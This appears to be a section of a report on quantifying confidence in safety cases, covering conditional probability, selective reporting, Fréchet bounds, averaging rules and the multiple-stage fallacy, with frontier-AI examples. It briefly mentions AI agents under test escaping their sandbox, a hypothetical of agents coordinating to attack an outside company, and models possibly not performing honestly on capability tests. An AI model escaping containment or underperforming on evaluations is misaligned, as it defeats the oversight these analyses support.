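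Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example from Zhao and colleagues in which the result depends almost entirely on the missing number. The system is safe if engineers have eliminated two hazards, and the sideclaim is that the list of hazards is complete. Confidence that the listed hazards are gone is 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues' method gives 89.5 per cent confidence in safety when confidence in the list is 85 per cent, and 86.4 per cent when confidence in the list is 0.01 per cent. Graydon and Holloway, who examined a dozen such methods for NASA, found so small a change implausible, and Bloomfield and Rushby agree. They instead multiply the two confidences, which gives 76.5 per cent in the first case and 0.009 per cent in the second, values they consider appropriate.

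Both sets of results fit the law of total probability. Setting $P(S \mid \neg A)$ to 0.864 gives almost exactly the figures from Zhao and colleagues, and setting it to zero gives the product. Neither value is a believable estimate. An incomplete hazard list should worry an engineer much more than 0.864 implies, but many systems with incomplete hazard lists never hurt anyone. As a lower bound, 0.009 per cent is correct but useless to a decision-maker. Bloomfield and Rushby would reject the case before calculating a probability, because they review the logic first and would not accept a sideclaim that almost nobody believes.

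In the conclusion of the same report they keep the term that the product leaves out. They write $P_{ok}$ for the probability that the assurance argument is correct, $R_{ok}$ for the risk if it is, and $R_{\neg ok}$ for an estimate of the risk without the argument. The overall risk is then

$$R = P_{ok}\,R_{ok} + (1 - P_{ok})\,R_{\neg ok}.$$

The figures above give $0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.108$, which is the doubt in the first table. Subtracting the product, 0.792, from one would instead give a risk of 20.8 per cent, nearly twice as high.

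### The chance that the argument itself is flawed

The same formula works when $A$ stands for the soundness of a whole argument instead of one named assumption. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe $X$ at one in a billion. They argue that this figure is only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of the catastrophe *given that the report's argument is sound*. The law of total probability gives $P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$, where the second term covers the case in which the argument is flawed.

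Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if it were. The second term alone is then one in a million, and $P(X)$ is just over that, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a more likely explanation than bad luck.

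Correcting an estimate of one in a billion for uncertainty raises it, because the estimate is so close to zero that almost any other value is higher. In general, more uncertainty could just as well lower an estimate. The correction also matters much only for tiny estimates. A flaw of this size would barely change an estimated 10 per cent chance of disaster.

Ord and colleagues use retractions in the biomedical literature to estimate how often careful arguments are flawed. Journals retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were read as closely as the top ones. That is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many never lead to a retraction. Since it comes from biomedicine, it applies only loosely to engineering arguments. Ord and colleagues add that people who build a model with a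 desired answer in mind are prone to reach that answer. A developer writing a safety case for its own product is in that position.

They divide the ways of going wrong into three, with $T$ for an adequate background theory, $M$ for an adequate model of the case at hand and $C$ for correct calculations:

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C).$$

Most auxiliary assumptions in AI safety cases belong under $M$. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 was a deadly model failure. The designers understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat. Calculation errors are also common, even where lives depend on the result. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that 1 to 2 per cent of administrations involve a wrong dose.

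The main test case is particle physics, where some people feared that colliders might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. An influential analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put an upper bound on this risk of 2 in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the bound.

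The safety argument was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions for billions of years, and nobody would have been around to observe the Earth if it hadn't. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. After correcting for the flaw, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original bound. The episode supports Ord and colleagues' point that experts easily miss flaws, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. How much a flaw matters depends on $P(X \mid \neg A)$, and Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to give it.

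Ord and colleagues get round this by asking how low the unknown number would have to be. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, with 6.5 billion lives at stake, then $P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$ must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, $P(X \mid \neg A)$ must be under 0.15 per cent, and somebody needs to argue for that. They stress that the figures are illustrative, but it is reasonable to ask for such an argument, and physicists had sometimes spoken as if none were needed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the collider, spoke at a conference of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. Checking could not show that a human argument is that unlikely to contain a mistake.

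AI safety cases can end up in the same position. The limit on catastrophic events in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is one in ten million per year. If the case has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the yearly chance of a catastrophic event given a flaw must be no more than 1 in 100,000 to keep the risk from flaws alone within the limit. One in 100 seems optimistic, because assumptions about isolation, scoring and test realism have all failed in the past year. The chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also harder to keep small than it is in physics, because a flaw such as inadequate elicitation is itself a way for the harm to come about.

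Some people have worried that this reasoning would prohibit everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that where nobody can describe a mechanism for disaster, not acting seems as likely to cause one as acting, so the two risks cancel out. That reply doesn't help with frontier AI, where the mechanisms are easy enough to describe. Ord and colleagues also allow for the possibility that their own argument is wrong. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that it was, and that the report's estimate of one in a billion should be taken at face value, averaging over both possibilities would still give about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

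A safety case can only partly include this correction for itself. It can state the doubt about each sideclaim and offer a second argument in case the first fails. But no argument can fully allow for its own flaws, as Ord and colleagues note, because estimating how likely it is to be flawed requires a further argument. Cautious inputs don't solve the problem either, because a test with a very strict pass mark can still measure the wrong thing.

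### Supposing a fact and learning it

So far the assessor has only supposed that $A$ is true. If she learns that $A$ is true and learns nothing else relevant, her confidence in $S$ should be $P(S \mid A)$, which is 0.99. Philosophers of probability have a principle that covers the condition that she learns nothing else relevant, and this condition matters.

Under the requirement of total evidence, a rational estimate of a hypothesis's probability should be conditional on all the relevant evidence one has (Schurz, 2025, *The requirement of total evidence*). Rudolf Carnap, among others, introduced the requirement in 1950. His later lecture, *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (1955), explains that when a speaker names no evidence, listeners take the estimate to rest on everything relevant that the speaker knows. If a developer writes "we are 99 per cent confident that the system is safe"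 and states the condition only in an appendix or not at all, readers will therefore wrongly assume that the figure already allows for the developer's doubts about elicitation.

The requirement rules out both omitting evidence and adding evidence one doesn't have. For a fact that is merely likely, Schurz prescribes Jeffrey conditioning, the calculation that gave 0.892. It averages the probabilities for the cases where the fact is true and where it is false, weighted by how likely each case is.

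*Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* points out that deductive logic does not have this problem. If premises entail a conclusion, ignoring a further premise does no harm, because no further premise can undo the entailment. But a new fact can lower a probability as well as raise it. A reviewer may therefore pass a safety case as logically valid without knowing what the developer left out, yet still be unable to say how probable its conclusion is.

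The best-known argument for using all the evidence, including the unwelcome parts, is a proof by the statistician I. J. Good from the 1960s, which Schurz illustrates with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 20 per cent overall, 95 per cent if the barometer has fallen and 15 per cent if it has not. Carrying the umbrella gains 3 units if it rains and loses 1 unit if it stays dry, and leaving it at home is worth nothing either way. Without the barometer reading, carrying the umbrella has an expected value of $0.2 \times 3 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.2$, so one should leave it at home. If the barometer has fallen, the expected value is 2.8, so one should take it. If it has not fallen, one should still leave it. These figures imply that the barometer falls on one day in 16, so checking it is worth $2.8/16$, or about 0.18 units a day, compared with nothing for never checking.

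Good proved the general result that free evidence can raise but cannot lower the expected value of a decision, provided the decision-maker responds to it sensibly. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and an article that Hosiasson published in 1931. The proof concerns someone who gathers evidence for her own decision, whereas a developer who wants permission to release a model may gain if the regulator does not see a bad result.

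The assessor's confidence before a check must equal the average of her confidence after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if passing the check would raise her confidence, failing it must lower it. Suppose her confidence in safety is 0.892 and she can find out for certain whether elicitation was adequate. There is an 80 per cent chance that her confidence will rise by 9.8 percentage points, to 0.99, and a 20 per cent chance that it will fall by 39.2 points, to 0.5. The two changes balance, because $0.8 \times 9.8 = 0.2 \times 39.2$. Developers sometimes want to count a passed check in their favour but treat a failed one as a problem with the check. Reviewers can object that if a failure would not lower confidence, a pass should not raise it.

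Real checks are imperfect, so a pass does not make $A$ certain. Suppose the check passes 95 per cent of the time when elicitation was adequate and 30 per cent of the time when it was not, and that its result affects confidence in safety only by changing the probability of $A$. After a pass, the probability of $A$ is $0.76/0.82$, about 0.93, and confidence in safety is 0.954. After a failure, confidence in safety is 0.609. A developer who wrote "we checked elicitation" after a pass and reported 0.99 confidence in safety would still understate the doubt by more than a factor of four.

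### Selective reporting

An assessor often learns a fact by being told it, and the fact that she was told can carry more information than the fact itself. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, use a puzzle about three prisoners, two of whom will be executed. Prisoner $a$ doesn't know which two. He asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die, and the jailer names $b$. If $a$ considers only that $b$ will die, his own chance of execution falls from two thirds to a half. But the jailer could have named somebody whether or not $a$ was going to die. If the jailer picks at random when both of the others are to die, $a$'s chance is still two thirds. If $a$ knows instead that the jailer avoids naming $c$ whenever he can, and the jailer names $c$, then $a$ can infer that $b$ will live and that he himself will die.

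Conditioning on the reported fact alone gives the right answer exactly when the report was equally likely in every situation in which it would have been true. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random", and Grünwald and Halpern show that it holds rather rarely. When it fails, *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) attributes the error to conditioning in the wrong sample space, not to conditioning itself. The wrong sample space lists what might be true but leaves out what the informant might have reported.

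Safety cases are exposed to this problem because developers choose what goes into them. Consider a new example with two independent facts, each with probability 0.8. Fact $A$ is that elicitation was adequate, and fact $B$ is that the test tasks resemble real misuse. The system is safe with probability 0.99 if both hold, 0.7 if exactly one holds and 0.3 if neither does. Before any report, confidence in safety is

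$$0.64 \times 0.99 + 0.32 \times 0.7 + 0.04 \times 0.3 \approx 0.87.$$

The developer has checked both facts and reports only favourable results. Its safety case truthfully states that elicitation was adequate ($A$) but does not mention whether the tasks are realistic ($B$). A reader who conditions only on $A$ still gives $B$ its original 80 per cent chance, so her confidence rises to $0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.7$, or 0.93. A reader who knows the developer's reporting policy infers that $B$ is false, because the developer would otherwise have reported it, and her confidence falls to 0.70.

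| What is true | Probability | What the developer reports | Confidence if the reader ignores omissions | Confidence if the reader knows the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | 0.64 | $A$ and $B$ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Only $A$ | 0.16 | $A$ | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Only $B$ | 0.16 | $B$ | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Neither | 0.04 | Nothing | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Average | | | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The last row gives averages over many such cases. Readers who know the policy are 87 per cent confident on average, which matches the share of systems that are safe. Readers who ignore omissions are 97 per cent confident on average about the same systems, which is 10 percentage points too high. Their confidence never goes down, whatever the developer finds, and by the argument about checks this alone proves that something is wrong with it.

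Usually a reader doesn't know the policy. The developer may have said nothing about $B$ because it never checked how realistic its tasks were. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it checked, the report of $A$ alone should leave her confidence at 0.89. If the chance is 90 per cent, her confidence should be 0.78. If she thinks the chance is above about 65 per cent, reading that elicitation was adequate should leave her *less* confident than she was before opening the document. *Robust Probability Updating* proposes rules for revising probabilities when the reporting mechanism is unknown. It is simpler to give the whole range, 0.70 to 0.93, and ask the developer whether it checked.

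### When may an assessor take the assumption as given?

An assessor can report $P(S \mid A)$ as her confidence without misleading anyone if somebody has checked $A$, she would have heard about a failed check, and her claim covers only conditions that somebody enforces while the system is in use.

The check has to leave little doubt, as the example of the imperfect elicitation check showed. Whether she would have heard about a failure depends on the terms of the check. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is encouraging because OpenAI cannot make Apollo drop a finding for being unfavourable. A developer's summary of its own tests offers no such protection unless it lists the checks that were planned, not just those that went well.

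Enforcement is required because many assumptions concern the future. Suppose a case claims with 0.99 confidence that an AI agent is safe while a monitor is running. If the agent stops whenever the monitor does, it never operates outside that condition, and 0.99 fairly describes the risk people will face. If the stop might fail, confidence falls in proportion to the chance that the agent runs unmonitored. With a 98 per cent chance that the monitor is running whenever the agent is, and a 50 per cent chance of safety otherwise, confidence is 0.98. The expiry rule in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is a similar condition, and it helps only if the developer withdraws or replaces the case when the allowance for progress runs out.

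Some assumptions can't be enforced. Nobody can limit how hard an attacker will try to get help from a model, so the figure has to include uncertainty about elicitation. Other assumptions look enforceable but aren't. The safety of OpenAI's testing depended on agents staying inside their sandbox, and in July they got out even though this condition had been written down.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a worked example, for ordinary software, of a check that justifies a higher figure. They use a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that gives the probability of each uncertain fact given the facts it depends on. Engineers derive both the software and a test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each test result is right, from a specification. If the specification is wrong, both are likely to be wrong, and a bad oracle may pass bad software. In the original argument, the oracle's correctness was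 an assumption with no supporting evidence.

An oracle is hard to inspect directly. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add an assessment of how testable the specification is, meaning how likely it is that tests derived from it would reveal its mistakes. In the network, a correct specification has a 95 per cent chance of being rated highly testable and an incorrect one has a 20 per cent chance. They then compare testing regardless of the rating with testing only when the rating is high:

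| | Any rating | High rating required |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect software passes its tests | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| Correct software passes its tests | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| Confidence in the software after a pass | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| Confidence in the software after a failure | 59.21% | 36.33% |

After passed tests, doubt falls from 0.51 to 0.15 per cent. After failed tests, confidence is much lower than before, as it should be, because a failure is now more often due to an error in the software and less often to an error in the oracle.

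Engineers can claim the 99.85 per cent because they rate the specification's testability first and go no further if the rating is low. Merely assuming that the specification is testable would not justify that figure. The published figures imply that confidence would be about 92.5 per cent if the tests passed but the rating was low. The 99.49 per cent in the table is an average over both ratings, and it is the most that anyone who hasn't checked the rating can claim.

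Bloomfield and Rushby say the probabilities in the network are "plucked from the air", and they recommend it for exploring how premises depend on one another, not for its particular values. The published results also don't match the inputs printed in the report. With those inputs, requiring a testable specification raises confidence from 99.79 to 99.91 per cent, instead of from 99.49 to 99.85. That gain of 0.12 percentage points is a third of the published one. To get the published results, a bad oracle has to pass incorrect software about 86 per cent of the time, but the printed table has 30 per cent.

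## How probable is a conclusion that needs several premises at once?

A safety case usually depends on more than one assumption. The inability argument assumes that elicitation was adequate, the model performed honestly, the tasks were realistic and the scoring was correct, and it fails if any of these assumptions is false. An assessor who has only a little doubt about each assumption can still have a lot of doubt that all four are true.

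The chain rule gives the probability that $n$ premises are all true:

$$P(A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n \mid A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_{n-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one premise, supposing that all the earlier ones are true. The rule holds for any premises in any order. If they are independent, the assessor can simply multiply the separate probabilities. The product falls quickly as the list grows:

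| Number of independent premises | Each has probability 0.99 | Each has probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 0.951 | 0.774 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.818 | 0.358 |

Someone who is 95 per cent sure of each of twenty independent premises should expect at least one of them to be false. Whether she could still be justified in believing all twenty is a separate question.

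Barrett and colleagues calculated that, for a fragment of the cyber case with seven components, a developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component to be 95 per cent confident in the fragment's top claim. They think this would be extremely hard to reach, and a full case has many more components.

### What if nobody knows how the premises are related?

The premises of a safety case are rarely independent. The same team may have chosen the tasks, written the scoring and done the elicitation, so a weakness in one suggests a weakness in the others. Even so, the premises' separate probabilities put limits on the probability of the conclusion.

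Take three premises with probabilities 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, and 1,000 systems that all look alike to the assessor. The first premise is false for 100 of them, the second for 150 and the third for 200. At worst these are all different systems, so 450 have a false premise and 550 have none. At best the failures overlap as much as they can and all fall among the same 200 systems, which leaves 800. Independence gives 612. In general, writing $p_i$ for the probability of premise $i$,

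$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i)\Big) \;\le\; P(A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \;\le\; \min_i p_i.$$

These limits are the Fréchet bounds. The lower bound is one minus the sum of the doubts about each premise, and the upper bound is the probability of the least probable premise. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which proposes a way of estimating confidence for AI agents, uses the same bounds and notes that the separate probabilities alone can't narrow the interval any further.

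Adding the doubts about each premise gives the exact doubt about the whole set when no two premises can fail together. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly say that the sum is exact when the failures are independent, but two independent premises with 10 per cent doubt each leave 19 per cent doubt about the pair, not 20. The sum is an upper bound whether or not the failures are independent.

The bounds are more useful when the doubts about the premises are small. If ten premises each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is between 0.90 and 0.99, which may be good enough for a decision. For twenty premises at 0.95 each, the range is 0 to 0.95, and an assessor has to find out how the premises are related to reach a useful estimate.

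When the question is whether several safeguards will all fail, the cautious estimate is the upper end of the interval, not the lower. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the example of two controls that fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. The probability that both fail is between 0 and 0.1. Assuming independence gives 0.02, a fifth of the worst case, so *R-BED* uses the bounds unless somebody has shown that the controls are independent. Multiplying the probabilities often gives a result close to the worst case when several premises must all hold, but it can greatly understate the chance that several safeguards all fail.

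### Why Assurance 2.0 gave up the product

In their 2020 manifesto, *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby recommended multiplying confidence in the subclaims, provided the subclaims are independent. As a more conservative alternative, they offered adding up the doubts about the subclaims. In December 2025 they stopped recommending either method for general use.

They give two reasons against multiplying the premises' probabilities. The first is that calculated confidence falls at every level of the argument, so the top claim always gets a very low figure. The second is that the result hardly depends on the argument's structure, although an author may use several subclaims for different reasons. One argument may divide up the circumstances a system could meet, while another gives two separate grounds for the same conclusion. The second reason is better, because a low figure is no objection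 to multiplying if the claim really does need twenty doubtful premises.

In their new method, the assessor chooses a rule according to how the subclaims support the parent claim. If the subclaims are diverse, meaning they support it in different ways, she multiplies the *doubts*. If they are partitioned, meaning each covers a separate set of circumstances, she averages her confidence in them, weighted by how much of the risk falls in each set. If one subclaim covers everything that the others cover, she uses the highest confidence. If they are cumulative, meaning they build on one another, she uses the chain rule. She then multiplies the resulting confidence by her confidence in the sideclaim.

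Bloomfield and Rushby apply all the rules, old and new, to three subclaims with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| Rule | Calculation | What it assumes | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | $1 - (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2)$ | All subclaims needed; nothing about dependence | 0.55 |
| Product | $0.9 \times 0.85 \times 0.8$ | All needed; independent | 0.612 |
| Cumulative | $0.9 \times 0.89 \times 0.95$ | All needed; the last two figures suppose that the earlier subclaims are true | 0.761 |
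| Mean | $(0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8)/3$ | Separate circumstances of equal weight | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | Weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Separate circumstances of unequal weight | 0.865 |
| Containment | Highest of the three | One subclaim covers all that the others cover | 0.9 |
| Diversity | $1 - 0.1 \times 0.15 \times 0.2$ | Each subclaim supports the parent in its own way; doubts independent | 0.997 |

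The weighted average contains a small error. As printed, the sum applies a weight of 0.3 to the subclaim at 0.8 and comes to 0.86. Getting the published 0.865 requires applying that weight to the subclaim at 0.85 instead.

With the same three confidences, the remaining doubt is 45 per cent under the rule in the first row and 0.3 per cent under the rule in the last, a factor of 150. The choice of rule therefore matters far more than changing the confidence in any subclaim by a few percentage points.

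### Can the parent claim be more probable than its weakest subclaim?

If the parent claim is true only when all three subclaims are true, its probability can't exceed 0.8. The last four rows of the table exceed that limit, so the mean of 0.85 must be the probability of some other kind of claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby instead define a concern as a scenario in which the parent claim is false, and measure confidence by how much of the total weight of concerns the subclaims eliminate. Adding a second subclaim therefore cannot lower confidence, and may raise it by eliminating concerns that the first left. Reviewers still begin with the logical review, checking whether each subclaim holds, and then estimate how much of the total weight the subclaims eliminate together.

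This picture fits when the parent claim can be true even if a subclaim is false, as with diverse subclaims. For example, if testing and static analysis (checking code without running it) each indicate that a program contains no unreachable code, and one of them is flawed, the other still supports the claim.

A weighted average also fits a partition, if the parent claim is about whichever circumstance the system actually meets. In another example from Bloomfield and Rushby, 60 per cent of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30 per cent from a second hazard alone and 10 per cent from everything else. Confidence that the system copes is 90, 95 and 80 per cent respectively, so the weighted average is 90.5 per cent. Multiplying by 99 per cent confidence in the sideclaim, that the partition has no gaps or overlaps, gives 89.6 per cent. That is a sensible figure for confidence that the system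 will cope with the situation that arises. If the claim is instead that the system can cope with all three, confidence can't be above 80 per cent, and independence would make it 68 per cent before any allowance for the sideclaim.

For AI misuse, the second question is usually the relevant one. The cyber template includes a claim, for each kind of attack, that the model gives no material help. Hazards that arise by chance can be weighted by how often they occur, but attackers choose which kind of attack to attempt. If the model does help with one kind, attackers will switch to it, whatever weight it had in the safety case. The top claim therefore needs every subclaim to be true, and averaging them would hide the weak one that attackers would exploit.

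Bloomfield and Rushby average the probabilities of three premises in their argument that tested software is correct. The premises are that the specification is correct (99 per cent), that the test oracle is correct (92 per cent) and that the software passed its tests (97 per cent), and the mean is 96 per cent. The mean is hard to defend here because the argument needs all three premises to hold, and they are not alternative circumstances of which one will arise. The chance that all three hold is between 88 and 92 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their figure does not account for how the premises depend on one another. Their belief network for the same example does.

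Graydon and Holloway's critique for NASA contains a useful test of any averaging rule. Two subclaims at 95 and 50 per cent confidence have a mean of 72.5. Splitting the first into ten smaller subclaims, each still at 95 per cent, raises the mean to 90.9 without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. A simpler defence of averaging is to keep the weights fixed, so that the ten parts together carry the original subclaim's half of the weight and the mean stays at 72.5.

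Graydon and Holloway also consider nineteen strong subclaims and one very weak one, which barely lowers the average. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that reviewers would have rejected the weak subclaim as false before the calculation began. That is convincing for a subclaim at 5 per cent, but less so for one at 70 per cent, which a reviewer might well accept. If the other nineteen are at 99 per cent, the mean is 97.6 per cent, but the chance that all twenty are true is at most 70 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest keeping the product and the sum of doubts as supplementary checks, which is worth doing because both are very sensitive to a single weak subclaim.

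Many safety cases don't record whether a claim needs all its supports or only one. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing such arguments, leaves this to expert judgement, as Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. Their own method requires the safety case's author to specify whether the supports concern the same claim, in which case the assessor pools them, or different claims joined by "and" or "or".

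They also replace the single probability with three numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With their usual settings, 18 favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1. With 180 favourable and 18 unfavourable observations, belief is again 0.9 but most of the remaining 0.1 is disbelief, a difference that a single confidence figure may not show. Bloomfield and Rushby think such methods are better suited to weighing evidence than to the reasoning above it, because the methods assess an argument's soundness and strength together.

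### Detecting an attack, revising the case and removing the system

In the extended cyber case, the claim that a developer can respond to a new type of attack within seven days has three subclaims. Using invented inputs, Barrett and colleagues calculated a probability of 48 per cent that monitoring detects every new attack within one day, 81 per cent that staff revise the safety case within five days of detection, and 56 per cent that staff take the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

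The product is $0.48 \times 0.81 \times 0.56$, or 21.8 per cent. The doubts are 52, 19 and 44 points, which add up to more than 100, so the sum-of-doubts bound is 0. The upper bound is 48 per cent, so an assessor who knew only the three separate probabilities could say that the probability of all the stages running on time is between 0 and 48 per cent.

Barrett and colleagues obtained the product by assuming independence, and they doubted the assumption. The three stages may share a budget, a team and research findings, and staff can't decide to take a system offline without information from monitoring. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the product needs no such assumption here, because this is a cumulative argument:

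$$P(\text{all three}) = P(\text{detection}) \times P(\text{revision} \mid \text{detection}) \times P(\text{removal} \mid \text{detection and revision}).$$

The subclaim about revision "within five days of a novel cyber attack being detected" assumes that somebody has detected the attack, and they read the removal subclaim the same way. If 81 and 56 per cent are the conditional probabilities, the product is exact.

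The numbers, as well as the wording, must reflect that "if". Someone who estimates 81 per cent for revision may be picturing a typical developer, but a developer who has just detected a new attack within a day is probably better than typical, with capable staff and enough money. Suppose, for illustration, that timely detection would raise the estimate for revision to 90 per cent, and that success in both would raise the estimate for removal from 56 to 75 per cent. The combined probability is then 32.4 per cent, about one and a half times the 21.8 per cent obtained by multiplying 48, 81 and 56. Multiplying the original figures is right only if the estimator had already made this adjustment.

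Even the exact product gives only the probability that every stage meets its own deadline, and the seven-day claim could be true even if one stage runs late. If monitoring catches an attack within an hour, staff can take nearly six days over the revision, or they could switch the model off first and revise the document later. The calculation also needs the sideclaim that no time passes between stages. Barrett and colleagues assign that sideclaim 80 per cent, which lowers the result to 17.4 per cent. This figure is best read as a lower bound on the probability of the seven-day claim.

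### Evidence for one premise and confidence in the rest

Evidence about one premise changes the probability of the whole set, even when it has no bearing on the other premises. In the invented example of 1,000 models, failing the hacking tests raised confidence in $H$, the claim that a model can't help a novice, from 0.60 to 0.88. Suppose that $X$, the claim that the developer's monitoring detects new attacks within a day, has probability 0.5 and has nothing to do with the model's ability or the tests. Confidence in "$H$ and $X$" then rises from 0.30 to 0.44, even though the tests contain no information about monitoring.

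Philosophers of science call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) explain in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence* that it first arose for simple deductive accounts, on which evidence confirms any hypothesis that entails it. If $H$ entails the evidence, so does "$H$ and $X$", even if $X$ is irrelevant. Accounts based on probability may appear to have the same problem.

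The usual reply is that adding an irrelevant claim weakens the support. Here the tests raise the probability of $H$ by 28 percentage points and that of "$H$ and $X$" by only 14. *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* objects that this result depends on how support is measured, and that the reply only reduces the conflict with intuition. The first objection applies here, because the tests multiply both probabilities by 1.46, so the support is identical when measured as a ratio.

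The arithmetic won't mislead an assessor who keeps the premises separate. The probability of $X$ is still 0.5 after the tests, so the probability that all the premises are true can't exceed 0.5, however many puzzles the model fails. But when a developer writes that test results "support the safety case", readers may think the results also support the premises nobody tested.

Crupi and Tentori extended the puzzle to evidence *against* a hypothesis and found the result more troublesome. If a model passes the hacking tests, confidence in $H$ falls 51 points, from 0.60 to 0.09, but confidence in "$H$ and $X$" falls only 26 points, from 0.30 to 0.04. Measured by the size of the drop, adding an irrelevant claim makes the counterevidence look weaker. A developer could benefit from this, even unintentionally, by reporting only how a poor result affects the whole case and not how it affects the premise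 being tested.

### Do long products make conclusions look too improbable?

Critics argue that people who break a question into stages and multiply the probabilities usually get an answer that is too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and reasoning, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's article *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50 per cent chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was at most 2 per cent.

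By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put the nomination at 75 per cent. The initial forecast may have been reasonable, since many people were surprised. According to Arbital, the error was probably in the probabilities for the later stages. If Trump passed four stages, he was a much stronger candidate than Silver believed, and the remaining probabilities should have reflected that. Adjusting far enough is hard even for someone who knows the rule, because imagining a surprise changes people's minds less than seeing one.

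Yudkowsky also objects that some of the listed stages may be unnecessary, because there may be several routes to an outcome. Trump, for example, won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the contested convention that was listed as the sixth. People also prefer to assign moderate probabilities, and multiplying enough of them makes any outcome look unlikely. A sceptic can therefore lower the estimate by listing more stages. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method.

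One of Yudkowsky's examples was an estimate by the blogger jefftk of the chance that cryonics would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), jefftk replied that he had used conditional probabilities, as a footnote said, and had looked for alternative routes but found none that mattered. He also said he had wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to add unnecessary obstacles. He conceded that it's hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, and that his first version had so many "other" categories that they alone gave a 75 per cent chance of failure. But he still thinks that going through the steps is better than guessing at the whole. He points out that businesses use this method to estimate how many visitors to a site will become customers, and do much better than by guessing the final rate directly.

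Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) multiplies conditional probabilities for a series of premises about an AI catastrophe. Carlsmith accepts several of the criticisms of this method. Someone reluctant to give any premise a very high probability will get a lower answer by adding premises, and the product is a lower bound because the catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false. But he warns that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things must be true for it to hold.

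The chain rule holds for any number of stages, so errors come from the inputs or from taking the probability of one route to the conclusion for the probability of the conclusion itself. An assessor can check whether she gives moderate figures out of habit by splitting a premise and seeing whether her overall answer changes. If she is 95 per cent confident in a premise and divides it into two independent and equally doubtful parts, she should give each about 97.5 per cent. If she gives each part 95 per cent, her confidence in the premise falls to about 90 per cent, though she has learned nothing new. Barrett and colleagues noticed the same effect in safety cases, where a more thorough case, with more of its claims written out, tends to get a lower score. A developer whose approval depends on the score then has a reason to write out fewer claims.

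The fallacy is more serious when the stages are steps towards an accident than when they are premises of a safety argument. In a safety argument, a joint probability that is too low understates safety and leads to delay or extra work, but for an accident it understates the danger. Before July 2026 an analyst might have given a 1 per cent chance to each of three events: agents under test escape their sandbox, they coordinate with one another, and they attack an outside company. If the events were independent, their joint probability would be one in a million. But agents capable of escaping are likely to be capable of the rest. If each later step has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the joint probability is one in 400, which is 2,500 times higher. An analyst who couldn't defend any estimate of the dependence would have to use the upper Fréchet bound, which is 1 per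 cent.

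## How much do several lines of evidence for the same claim add?

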